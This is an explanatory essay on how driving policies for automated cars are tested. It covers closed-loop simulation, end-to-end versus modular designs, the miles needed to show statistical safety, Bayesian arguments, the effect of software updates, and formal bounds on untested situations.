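# Have learned driving policies been tested in enough situations to be trusted?

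## What it means to test a driving policy enough

A driving policy is the rule that determines what an automated car does next, given its sensor readings. In current systems, the rule is a neural network or a larger system built around one. It takes in camera images, often with readings from radar and from lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. It outputs either steering, braking and acceleration or a planned path that simpler software then follows. Engineers fit the rule to large amounts of recorded and simulated driving instead of writing it line by line, so they have to find out afterwards how it behaves.

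Developers can't test a driving policy in every possible traffic situation because there are far too many. Any verdict that a policy is ready for the road therefore relies on inferring how it will behave in untested situations from how it behaved in tested ones. How much testing that inference needs depends on what the developer wants to promise. Two people who disagree about whether a car has been tested enough may have different promises in mind.

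### A car approaches a row of cones

A car is doing 45 miles per hour in the right-hand lane of a three-lane road. Two hundred metres ahead, a slanting row of orange cones closes the lane, and beyond them two people are repairing the surface. A van is coming up in the middle lane.

The state is everything about the car and its surroundings that affects what happens next, including the car's speed, the position of each cone, the wetness of the road, and whether the van's driver is willing to let anyone in. The state space is the set of all possible states. An action is a control choice, such as a steering angle or a braking force, and the action space is the set of all possible actions. *SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on generating hard test scenes, writes a policy as π(u | s), the probability of taking action u in state s, where u combines steering, throttle and brake. In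 practice the car can observe only part of the state, because no sensor measures things like the van driver's willingness to let others in.

The next state depends on the current one, the car's action and what everyone else does. If the car brakes early, the van goes by and a gap opens behind it. If the car drifts left instead, the van's driver may or may not brake. Driving is a closed loop because each action changes the situation the policy must handle a moment later.

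A closed-loop test keeps that feature. In an open-loop test, the tester plays a recording and compares the policy's output with what the human driver did, but the policy's output doesn't change what happens next in the recording. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a post by the largest American robotaxi operator, likens this to stepping into a video replay. A policy that brakes half a second late at the cones scores almost perfectly against the recording, because its output matches the human's in nearly every frame. On the road at 45 miles per hour, the car would travel ten metres in that half second, and it may have needed that distance to brake.

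A scenario class is a group of situations that share stated features, such as a lane closed by cones. Exposure is how often a vehicle encounters situations in a class, per mile or per hour. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the developer intends the vehicle to drive itself. According to the law firm Sidley, a draft UN regulation on automated driving would require manufacturers to describe this domain by geography, road type and condition, speed limit, weather, lighting and surrounding traffic.

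Leaving roadworks out of the operational design domain would reduce the testing a developer has to do, but would not eliminate it. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that older safety standards could rely on a human operator to keep a machine within its limits, whereas a driverless car has to detect for itself that it has left them and then respond acceptably. Cones can appear overnight on a street that had none, so the car must at least recognise them, and someone has to test whether it does.

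### How developers train a policy

In the older method, imitation, developers record human drivers and adjust the network's internal weights until its output on the recordings matches what the humans did. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces this method from ALVINN, an early network that mapped road images to steering commands, through PilotNet, which did the same with modern networks on real roads. Later systems added the route as an input, because the same view of a junction calls for different steering depending on where the car is going.

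A well-known weakness of imitation is that the recordings contain few examples of recovering from mistakes. Human drivers mostly merge well before a lane closure, so they include thousands of smooth merges and hardly any that begin fifteen metres from the first cone. A policy that merges slightly late ends up in a situation with few recorded examples, where its next output is likely to be worse, and the errors compound. This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training or test data and those the car meets in use. A new city with differently shaped cones would be another. Guan and colleagues describe one remedy, adding artificially disturbed driving to the training data so that the network can learn to recover.

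Reinforcement learning addresses the same weakness in a different way. The policy drives in a simulator, and a scoring rule rewards progress and penalises errors such as hitting a cone. Training adjusts the weights to raise the expected value of Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, uₜ), where r is the reward at each moment t and γ is one, or slightly below one to make later rewards count a little less. Because the simulator is a closed loop, the policy gets practice at recovering from its own mistakes. But that practice is limited to scenes the simulator contains, and is only as realistic as the simulated van's behaviour.

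Developers combine learning from recorded driving with reinforcement learning. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a policy that once relied heavily on recordings of human driving and now also learns from the fleet's driverless trips and through reinforcement learning in simulation.

### One network or several stages

Engineers traditionally split the driving task into stages. A perception stage finds the cones and the van, a prediction stage forecasts where the van will go, a planning stage picks a path, and a control stage follows it. Each stage passes its output to the next in a fixed format. An end-to-end policy is one network that developers train as a whole, from sensor input to planned path or controls, with no hand-written stages in between.

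The argument for doing this is that separately built stages are optimized for the wrong targets. Guan and colleagues note that perception modules may improve on detection scores that are only weakly related to planning. A detector can earn the same credit for finding a spare cone on the verge as for finding the first cone of the closure, though only the second should change the car's path. If the training signal runs back from the final driving decision through the whole network, the network learns to extract the information needed for that decision. Teslarati reported that Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, made this argument for Tesla's single network.

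The label "end-to-end" covers more systems than the debate around it suggests. Guan and colleagues count a system as end-to-end if training optimises it for the final driving output, even when it also produces recognisable intermediate results such as object lists. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov has made a similar point. He says the phrase describes a way of training, which can also be used for a network with modules inside.

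Driving systems on the road in 2026 differ in design. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) lists Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of end-to-end networks, which go from raw sensor data to steering. Waymo's cars use a hybrid. One component fuses the sensor readings into objects, a vision-language model interprets unusual scenes, and a decoder turns both outputs into a path. Training signals run through all three, and a separate validation layer checks each path before the car follows it. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, keeps five named functions (localisation, perception, prediction, planning and control) and adds an independent collision checker, according to the company's text in CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026).

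Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. He is an interested party, and Axios observed that the standards Waymo recommends would favour the firm with the longest record. Understanding AI suspects that both camps exaggerate the difference between their approaches, because Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system" and the company has not explained how it works.

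### Coverage of the training data and coverage of the tests

Coverage is the share of a stated set of situations, states or actions that testing has reached. People also use the word for what the training data contain, and the two meanings are easy to confuse.

*A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) treats training coverage as the limit on what a policy can learn, and proposes that developers collect scenes based on their value instead of aiming for volume. It scores each scene with a weighted sum of how dangerous the scene is, how uncertain the current model is about it, and how much it differs from the scenes already in the training set. A lane closure at night in the rain, with half the cones knocked over, would score much higher than the ten-thousandth lane closure in sunshine.

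Test coverage affects whether a developer can tell that a policy has learned to handle a situation. If a developer trains a policy on ten thousand clips of traffic cones but never tests it on cones, they have reason to hope it learned to handle them, but no measurement. If they take the test clips from those same ten thousand, the policy could score well by memorising them. A less obvious problem arises when the training and test scenes all come from one fleet in one dry city. Neither set will include a road closure on a wet night, so the test score can be high even though the policy has never been trained or tested on one.

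Zoox's published method is one way around this. Besides replaying fleet logs, the company searches synthetic scenes for conditions that lead to a simulated crash. It also uses a closed course to stage some scenes that logs rarely contain and simulators reproduce badly.

### Three meanings of "enough"

On one reading, a driving policy has been tested enough once the evidence shows that, on average, it hurts people less often per mile than human drivers do on comparable roads. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) calls this criterion by its usual name, positive risk balance, and warns that a national fatality rate is a poor benchmark for a car that drives only in certain places. Zoox uses this type of measure as its main metric. It estimates miles per collision, per injury and per death, and compares them with human crash data adjusted for the road speeds in its service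 area.

One standard for enough testing is **competence in every scenario class that matters**. The developer has to show acceptable behaviour separately for each class, such as cones, school buses or flooded underpasses, however rare it is.

A policy can have a low average rate of harm and still fail completely in one class of situation. The average rate is the sum, over all classes, of exposure multiplied by harm per encounter. In an invented example, human drivers cause one injury crash per million miles. The policy causes 0.2 per million miles in all classes but one, cones just past the crest of a hill at night, which a car meets ten times in a million miles. The policy drives into the closed lane every time it meets them, and one entry in fifty injures somebody. That adds 10 × 1/50 = 0.2, for a total of 0.4 injury crashes per million miles, which is 60% below the human rate.

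So the policy passes on average harm even though it always fails in one class. Each week, a fleet covering four million miles would enter forty closed lanes, and it would injure road workers or passengers about four times every five weeks. If the class were ten times rarer, its contribution to average harm would fall to 0.02, too small to notice.

Koopman and Widen think this is a fault even if the total is still so much lower. They imagine a technology that halves road deaths while doubling the number of pedestrians killed, and expect many people to reject it. The American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has also historically looked for specific defects without weighing them against a vehicle's net record. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers a recall of Waymo cars that could enter freeway construction zones at speed. Zoox concedes that its average metric is "not sufficient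 to cover rare collision avoidance scenarios", and adds a separate set of these scenarios in which the robotaxi must match or beat a normal human driver in simulation.

Requiring a policy to be competent in every class of situation has its own weakness, because someone has to define the classes. In the example, the policy might handle 99% of all cone closures, so it would pass in the class "lane closed by cones". The failure would show only if someone made a separate class for closures "past a crest, at night". But if the classes are split finely enough, none of them contains enough tests to support any conclusion.

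Koopman and Widen explain why a list of classes of situations may never be long enough. If hazards follow a heavy-tailed distribution, with a very large number of kinds that each occur very rarely, then much of the remaining risk comes from kinds that nobody listed before launch. One would therefore want an argument that also justifies trusting the policy in situations that were never listed or tried.

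A proof can do that within limits. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) applies a method called bound propagation to networks that steer from camera images in poor visibility. The method passes a whole range of inputs through the network layer by layer and computes a range that the output cannot leave. For the cones, such a proof could cover every density of haze from none to some stated maximum, where a test campaign would try perhaps six. It would not cover inputs outside the range the engineer specified, such as a cone lying on its side. A bound on the steering angle also does not by itself show that the steering is right.

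An average rate also supports weaker conclusions about untried situations. Past miles can be used to forecast next year's miles if both are drawn from the same mix of situations. The forecast is no longer supported if that mix changes, which is called distribution shift, and moving to a new city is enough to cause this.

### Why an end-to-end policy makes the question harder

When a driving system has separate stages, a tester can check whether perception reports the cones and, separately, whether the planner leaves the lane when given the cones. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that fixed interfaces let engineers check each service on its own, provided that each one performs to its specification. This can greatly reduce the number of tests. If perception has to handle a hundred appearances of a closure and planning has to handle a hundred traffic patterns, two hundred tests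 cover the parts. For a network with no usable boundary between perception and planning, a tester would have ten thousand combinations to cover.

That saving is smaller than it seems, because it assumes that the interface carries everything that matters. A planner tested on perfect cone positions may do badly when real perception supplies positions that flicker and are off by half a metre, so modular systems also need whole-car tests. After a failure, though, their engineers can check whether the cones were missing from the object list. Waymo gives this kind of inspection as one reason for keeping structured outputs inside its network.

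Adding a validation layer to an otherwise monolithic design gives engineers one more part they can test separately. The layer's value depends on what it checks. A closed lane is often empty beyond the first few cones, so a layer that checks only for collisions would not flag driving down it. Waymo says its layer also checks for compliance with traffic laws, which should help if the layer detects that the lane is closed.

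Retraining is the other difficulty, because it can change any of a network's outputs. Engineers who rewrite a hand-written rule can usually work out which behaviours depend on it, but retraining a network to fix its behaviour at cones may also change its behaviour at crossings, since the same weights govern both. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on image classifiers, defines the negative flip rate as the share of all cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. A model's error rate can fall from 5% to 4% even when half of the remaining errors are new.

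*ContinualDrive* (2026) measured something similar in driving. It updated two learned planners on one group of scenarios after another and checked performance on the rest. Diffusion Planner's closed-loop score showed no detectable change through six updates, then dropped by 0.468 on a scale from 0 to 1 after an update on a group labelled "stationary". The same group caused a collapse again when the updates came in a different order, and the next update reversed it. The same update had only mild effects on the other planner, PlanTF, and training on scenes of waiting for pedestrians lowered the error on other groups in all twelve PlanTF runs. Retraining therefore does not always do harm, but its effect was hard to predict from the content of the update. Both planners work from descriptions of the scene rather than camera images, so a modular system with a learned planner is exposed to this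 problem too. In an end-to-end policy, retraining can change the perception as well as the planning.

The same thing may have happened in deployed cars. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* describes a recall of Waymo cars that moved off again while a school bus still had its warning lights on. The recall covered only software from the release of 20 August 2025 until that of 5 November. Those dates are consistent with an update having introduced the fault, but they do not prove it.

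Test results therefore apply to the version of the software that was tested. Zoox recalculates its risk estimate before every safety-relevant release. A developer who wants to count miles from an earlier version needs some reason to think the new one drives the same way.

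## How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

A developer who promises that a driving policy will cause less harm per mile than human drivers can try to prove it by driving the policy and counting harmful events. This method requires no knowledge of how the policy works inside and no list of scenario classes, but it needs many miles, and more of them for rarer harms.

### A run of clean miles

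Suppose a car has the same small chance p of killing someone in every mile, regardless of what happened in earlier miles. Its chance of driving one mile without killing anyone is 1 − p, so its chance of driving n miles without killing anyone is (1 − p)ⁿ.

Let p be the highest acceptable death rate per mile. A car with a higher rate could still drive n miles without a death by luck, but the chance of that is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as n grows. Once that chance falls to 5%, driving n miles without a death shows with 95% confidence that the car's rate is below p. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p when p is tiny, n is about 3/p miles. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

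*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study, applies the rule to the American death rate for 2013, 1.09 per 100 million miles. With p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, the cars must drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. At 50% confidence, which the car industry sometimes accepts for components, 64 million miles would be enough.

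The 95% means that a car worse than the limit would pass the test at most one time in twenty, not that this particular car has a 95% chance of being safe. A car safer than the limit can also fail the test. One that kills half as often as human drivers has only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and one that kills a tenth as often has a 74% chance. If one death occurs, supporting the same claim takes about 4.7/p miles in total, or 435 million.

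Aviation engineers had already run into this problem. At NASA, Butler and Finelli started from the same formula in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Their target was one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, or about 10 billion hours between failures. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, a tester would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure. The test for cars is nearly three thousand times shorter, because the death rate with human drivers works out at one death in 3.7 million hours, assuming a speed of 25 miles per hour.

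### Why the larger figures run to billions

A test with no deaths gives only an upper bound on the death rate. To estimate the rate itself, a developer has to count deaths, and counts of rare events vary by chance. If the expected number of deaths is x, the actual number will typically differ from x by about √x, which is half of x when x is 4 and a tenth of x when x is 100.

Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles it would take to estimate a fleet's death rate to within 20% of the true rate, at 95% confidence. That requires 1.96/√x = 0.2, where x is the number of deaths, so x is about 96. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to have that many deaths. Because the error shrinks with the square root of x, an estimate within 5% would take sixteen times as many miles.

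Showing an improvement on human drivers is hard for the same reason. Say the fleet's true death rate is 20% below the human one. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would kill about 54 people on average and the fleet about 43. The gap of 11 is just large enough to rule out luck at 95% confidence, but the fleet's own count will land above 43 about half the time, and then the test fails. To have an 80% chance of success, the fleet needs 11 billion miles. The general formula is

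n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

where H is the human rate, λ is the fleet's true rate, and the two numbers set the 95% confidence and the 80% chance of success. The gap between the rates is squared, so small improvements are very expensive to prove. For a 5% improvement, Kalra and Paddock get 215 billion miles, which they call "almost ludicrous".

They also converted these distances into years of driving for a fleet of 100 cars, which would need 400 years to cover 8.8 billion miles. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, calls that figure "just silly". A hundred thousand cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the same distance in 14 years. He is right that a larger fleet would need fewer years, but it would still have to drive the same number of miles.

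The mileage estimate is, if anything, too low, because the calculation treats the human death rate as exactly known. That rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. It also includes motorcyclists, who die at about twenty times the overall rate. Excluding them would lower the benchmark, so it would take more miles to show that a car beats it.

### Injuries, crashes and much safer cars

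Injuries and crashes are far more common than deaths, so the same formulas give much lower mileages. These are Kalra and Paddock's results at 95% confidence.

| Aim | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the rate is no higher, with no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
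| Show a 20% improvement, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

By 2026, Waymo's driverless fleet had driven over 200 million miles. That is more than any of the mileages given here for injuries and crashes, but a small fraction of the billions needed for deaths.

The choice of benchmark can change the required mileage as much as the choice of event. Jäger, Krolo and Jäger (2025), in *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers*, used records of human ride-hail drivers on San Francisco streets with limits up to 35 miles per hour. Those drivers had a crash every 15,414 miles, 34 times the national rate of reported crashes, though fewer than one in five crashes carried a meaningful risk of injury. Assuming that one of the two drivers is usually to blame, Jäger and colleagues doubled the distance per crash and applied the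 rule of three. A driverless fleet would then need to drive only about 92,000 miles without causing a crash, or 510,000 without causing one that risked injury. Both figures depend on who assigns blame, and for the driverless cars Jäger and colleagues had to judge it themselves from brief crash reports.

A low crash rate also doesn't establish a low death rate. In Kalra and Paddock's figures, human drivers had one death for every 174 reported crashes, but a learned policy could have a different ratio. It might avoid nearly all the low-speed collisions that make up much of the human total and still drive into a closed lane at 45 miles per hour.

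Cars that are much safer than human drivers need fewer test miles to show it. Kalra and Paddock's formula is an approximation that works best with at least 30 deaths. Tests of these cars allow for only a few, so the figures here come from an exact calculation. A car that halves the human death rate needs about 1.8 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that its rate is lower. A car that cuts the rate by 80% needs about 580 million miles, and one that cuts it by 90% needs about 435 million.

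Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, argues in *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles* that regulators should instead ask whether a car is unlikely to be much worse than a human driver, and should withdraw it if its record turns bad. Teenagers already get licenses on that basis. This test needs fewer miles, since a car ten times as deadly as human drivers would probably kill someone within its first 10 million. But if deaths are the measure, the public learns that a car is bad only after people have died, so a regulator would want to act on injuries, minor crashes and near misses first.

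### What the count assumes

All of these figures treat p as a constant. *Software Reliability Growth Models Predict Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement Events* (2018) states that the 275 million miles apply only to a fixed version of the system, driven in conditions that reflect typical use.

Typical use matters because p is an average over easy and hard miles, so miles driven without incident, mostly in dry daylight, are weak evidence of safety on wet nights. The software engineer Peter Bishop estimated that about a million miles would be enough to assess crash risk. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, added that the cars must face the same conditions as human drivers, and just as often.

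The formula also assumes that the miles are independent. When a thousand cars running the same policy pass the same roadworks on the same evening, their outcomes are not independent. If the policy can handle the cones, nearly all the cars will get past, so the last 999 clean passes add little evidence to the first. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, consider independence a tolerable approximation as long as mishaps are rare. That is plausible for deaths spread over a country, but less so for mishaps in a fleet that circles a few districts.

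Incomplete records can also mislead a safety assessment. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that either lets the car proceed or intervenes. Four errors in 50,000 decisions might be four needless stops or four missed hazards. The paper shows that if the log records only that the monitor erred, an assessor who tries to be cautious about the missing detail can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

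Lorenzo Strigini, who helped develop much of this theory, concedes that the assumptions are normally wrong. In an email that Jones quotes, he still defends the calculation as a check on what the evidence could show in the best case. If a developer's mileage is too small even when every mile counts in full, it is also too small when some count for less.

### What a software update does to the count

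Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and gets a new version of its policy every ten weeks, so each version drives at most 40 million miles. If a version drives all 40 million without a death, we can be 95% confident that its death rate is below 7.5 per 100 million miles, about seven times the human rate. The fleet passes 275 million miles in 16 months, but those miles are spread across seven versions.

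Engineers disagree about whether the developer may add those miles up. Chambers (2016) takes the strictest view, arguing in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* that changing a single line of code cancels any safety claim based on earlier use. Templeton thinks the previous version's miles still matter, because each revision closely resembles the one before and is heavily tested before release. He accepts that no fixed version will reach hundreds of millions of miles until fleets are massive.

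Chambers's rule would throw away a lot of useful evidence, but there is a good reason for it. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that there is no limit to the damage a bad fix can do. The only way they see to become confident that a fix introduced no new fault is to run the software for a long time without a failure. This warning applies more strongly to a learned policy, since retraining can change any of its behaviour.

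Another way to use old miles is to project the trend. Reliability growth models fit a curve to the failures found so far and predict the failure rate of the latest version. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% over six bug fixes. But the fitted curve reached aviation standards only after 23 fixes, and just finding the 23rd bug would have taken about 340,000 years.

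Testing finds the common faults first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini show this in a command-and-control system, where increasing the total testing time nearly twelvefold increased the time between failures less than fourfold.

The standard growth model can also fit driving data badly. When Jäger and colleagues looked at how often Waymo's test cars dropped out of autonomous mode because of software problems, the rate rose before it fell. The model fitted so badly that they could not make a forecast, and they didn't know which software versions the cars had been running. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, consider such projections useful for planning a test programme but not for deciding whether a car is safe.

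### Starting from prior evidence

Developers already know something about a car before they put it on the road, and Bayesian statistics can account for that knowledge. It starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates them as the car drives more miles.

Littlewood and Strigini calculated that, without useful prior knowledge, a system that has run for t hours without a failure has a t/(t + s) chance of surviving another s hours. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure therefore has even odds of surviving 1,000 more. They concluded that anyone who wants to claim extreme reliability after a feasible amount of testing must already have largely believed the claim before the test began.

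The prior is hard to justify. Few engineers could defend a probability for every possible death rate, and the shape of a curve chosen for convenience may decide the result. Strigini, Zhao and their colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this problem. The assessor states only one or two beliefs that they can defend, then calculates the least favourable result across all priors consistent with those beliefs.

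In the main example, a developer is 90% sure before road testing that the policy's death rate is at most ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile, a hundredth of the human rate. The developer has no opinion about how the other 10% of the probability is spread. The least favourable assumption puts all of it just above the human rate, p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, because a much worse car would probably have killed someone early on.

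The odds that the car is good therefore start at 9 to 1. To be 95% sure, the developer needs odds of 19 to 1, so the road test has to multiply them by 19/9, or about 2.11. A clean run of n miles is about e^((p − ε)n) times as likely with the good car as with the bad one. Setting this factor equal to 2.11 gives (p − ε)n = 0.747, so n is 69 million miles, a quarter of the 275 million.

A developer who starts with less confidence needs more miles. With 10% prior confidence, the odds start at 1 to 9, and the same steps give 476 million miles. The break-even point is close to 50% prior confidence, which gives 273 million miles.

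After a death, a strong prior can also require more miles than a weak one. Suppose one person has died and the developer wants to claim a death rate 62% below the human one. Zhao and colleagues find that this takes 3.9 billion miles with the 90% prior, compared with 1.15 billion with a prior that treats all death rates as equally likely. Even if no one dies, the 90% prior never supports a claim of a death rate below ε, however far the fleet drives.

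So a lot depends on where the 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest simulation, checks on simple backup systems that can stop the car, and the record of similar products. A good enough record is hard to get. Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that a development method succeeds again at (n + 1)/(n + 2) if it has succeeded n times out of n and nothing was known about it beforehand. To reach 90%, a developer would need eight earlier policies, all a hundred times safer than human drivers. Proving that level of safety for just one policy from clean miles alone would take 27.5 billion miles. Backup systems are a better source, since engineers can verify simple ones separately, but they only help if they detect the danger. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, warns that even intensive and expensive analyses showing that accidents are improbable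 enough often turn out to be wrong.

### How much an old mile is worth

The same method can put numbers on the dispute about updates. Suppose version A has driven the 69 million clean miles in the example, and the developer replaces it with version B. Zhao and colleagues calculated how far B must drive, without a death, to support the same claim of matching human drivers:

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Clean miles B needs |
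|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

The last figure means that B needs more miles than A did, even though the developer thinks B is probably no worse. This is because the developer had a strong prior for A, but for B has only the belief that it is no worse than A, with 20% doubt. In the least favourable case, that doubt means A is excellent and B is slightly more dangerous than a human driver. A's clean miles can't count against this possibility, because A is already excellent in that case.

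Miles driven before an update are therefore strong evidence of safety only if the developer can show that the update did no harm. For a retrained network, 99% confidence in that is hard to justify, given the sudden collapse in the ContinualDrive experiments. Testing the new version against the old one can raise the confidence, but only for the kinds of situation tested.

Assessors also have to decide how much old evidence counts when an unchanged car moves to new conditions. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, observe that assessors often either reuse it in full or discard it. In their example, a car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, because difficult scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. On their assumptions,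 1,000 clean winter scenarios count for as much as about 120 summer ones, and adding more winter scenarios soon stops helping. The ratio depends on the priors they chose, so it isn't suitable for a real fleet, but the example shows that old evidence can receive partial credit. They leave combining this approach with software updates to future work.

### Smaller promises and single situations

Bishop and colleagues propose that developers make more modest claims about a limited period, such as a 90% chance that a fleet will cause no accidents in the next year. Each period without an accident then justifies a claim about a longer one. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula for someone with no prior knowledge, a fleet that has driven 90 million miles without causing an accident has a 90% chance of driving another 10 million without causing one. A growing fleet drives those 10 million miles sooner,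 so the claim covers less time, and the developer may have to add cars more slowly to keep the risk within the agreed limit.

None of this shows that a policy is competent in a particular scenario class. The rule of three works for encounters as well as miles, so 3,000 clean encounters show with 95% confidence that a policy fails in fewer than one in a thousand. But a car that meets cones just past the crest of a hill at night ten times in a million miles would have to drive 300 million miles to collect them, which is more than the 275 million needed for deaths of every kind. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for assessing learned components, estimates the failure probability separately for each situation, so that easy miles don't hide a lack of evidence about rare situations. That evidence still has to come from staged tests or simulation, where testers can make rare encounters as common as they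 like. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, twenty years after their original paper, that fast computers had made very long simulated tests practical. The results still depend on whether the simulator, and the rule that decides what counts as a failure, can be trusted.

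## What theory and proof say about situations never visited

Developers can choose the situations in staged or simulated tests, but covering the state space systematically would take too many tests.

A lane closure might have ten features that can vary, such as the car's speed, its distance from the first cone, the van's speed and position, the spacing of the cones and the density of the haze. Testing ten values of each feature in every combination would take 10¹⁰ (ten billion) tests, and d features would take 10ᵈ. At 20 seconds per test, ten thousand simulators would need about eight months for ten features. Adding a second vehicle with five more features would raise that to more than 60,000 years.

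This count matters only for a guarantee that covers every combination. A tester who wants an average failure rate can sample combinations at random, in proportion to how often they occur in traffic. The rule of three then gives the number of clean draws needed, and that number doesn't depend on how many features there are. As with clean miles, though, the draws can miss a failure that occurs only in one kind of closure.

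### When one test can cover its neighbours

Nobody tests a bridge under every possible weight of lorry, because a bridge that holds 40 tonnes will hold 39. The mathematical form of this idea for driving is a Lipschitz bound, a limit on how fast an outcome can change as the situation changes:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × (distance between x and y)

Here x and y are two situations, f is the outcome, and L is the limit. Let f be the smallest gap between the car and any cone during the merge. Suppose a test at 45 mph leaves a gap of 1 metre, and the gap can't shrink by more than 0.1 metres for each mph of difference in speed. Then this one test shows that the car clears the cones at every speed between 35 and 55 mph. In general, a test covers every situation whose distance from the tested one is less than the safety margin divided by L.

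If this allowed the tester to use three values per feature instead of ten, ten features would take 59,049 tests, which is feasible. But the number of tests would still grow exponentially with the number of features, and twenty features would take 3.5 billion.

The harder problem is finding a usable L for a neural network. A network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. Multiplying the largest possible stretch of every layer gives the simplest guaranteed bound on L. If each of ten layers can at most double a difference, the bound is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The true L may be far smaller, because the differences that one layer stretches most are rarely the ones that the next layer stretches most. A tester who can prove only the bound of 1,024 must place tests about a thousand times closer together than for a network with L = 1.

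The outcome also depends on many decisions in a row. If a small difference in the car's position grows by 5% at each step, it is about 130 times as large after 100 steps, or ten seconds at ten decisions per second. Some outcomes also change abruptly. At a certain distance from the van, the policy switches from merging ahead of it to merging behind it. Two almost identical situations on either side of that switch can lead to quite different drives, so no modest L holds there, and a mistake there is also most likely to cause a crash.

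### Whether tests must cover every action

Testing a fixed driving policy doesn't require trying every sequence of actions the car could take. With five levels of steering and five of acceleration, a car has 25 choices at each moment, so a ten-second drive with 100 decisions has 25¹⁰⁰ possible sequences. From a given starting state, with the other road users behaving in a given way, a deterministic policy follows only one of them, and a tester sees that sequence by letting the policy drive in a closed loop. If the policy picks its actions partly at random, the tester has to repeat the run, but still sees only actions that this policy takes. The actions of other drivers do add to the number of tests, because they are part of the situation the policy has to handle.

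Coverage of actions becomes important when a developer judges a policy from someone else's driving. A company with millions of miles of recordings from human drivers, or from its previous software, may want to use them to score a new policy without putting it on the road. But if the human braked early for the cones and the new policy would brake late, the recording doesn't show how the van would have responded to the late braking. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) gets around this in CARLA, an open driving simulator, by running the same scene again with a different action, which can't be done in real traffic.

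Statisticians have a partial remedy, importance sampling. It counts each recorded drive more heavily the more typical it is of the new policy. The weight is a product over all the decisions in the drive:

w = ∏ₜ π(uₜ | sₜ) / π₀(uₜ | sₜ)

The numerator is the probability that the new policy would take the recorded action, and the denominator is the probability that the recorded driver would take it. Suppose a drive lasts two seconds, with ten decisions per second, and that at each of the 20 decisions the recorded driver was equally likely to brake or coast, while the new policy always brakes. Each time the driver braked, the ratio is 1/0.5 = 2. A drive with braking at all 20 decisions gets a weight of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, and every other drive gets a weight of zero. The weighted average is right in the long run, but the developer needs about a million drives to expect one with a nonzero weight.

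*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) shows how to avoid the product by comparing how often the two policies visit each state. This method needs only one ratio for the state and one for the action, however long the drive. In the paper's example, the states form a circle. One policy mostly moves clockwise and the other mostly anticlockwise, so their sequences of moves have little in common, but both spend the same share of time in each state. But the method requires estimating those shares for a policy that has never driven. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) also shows that over drives of limited length, the newer weightings don't always give steadier estimates than the plain product.

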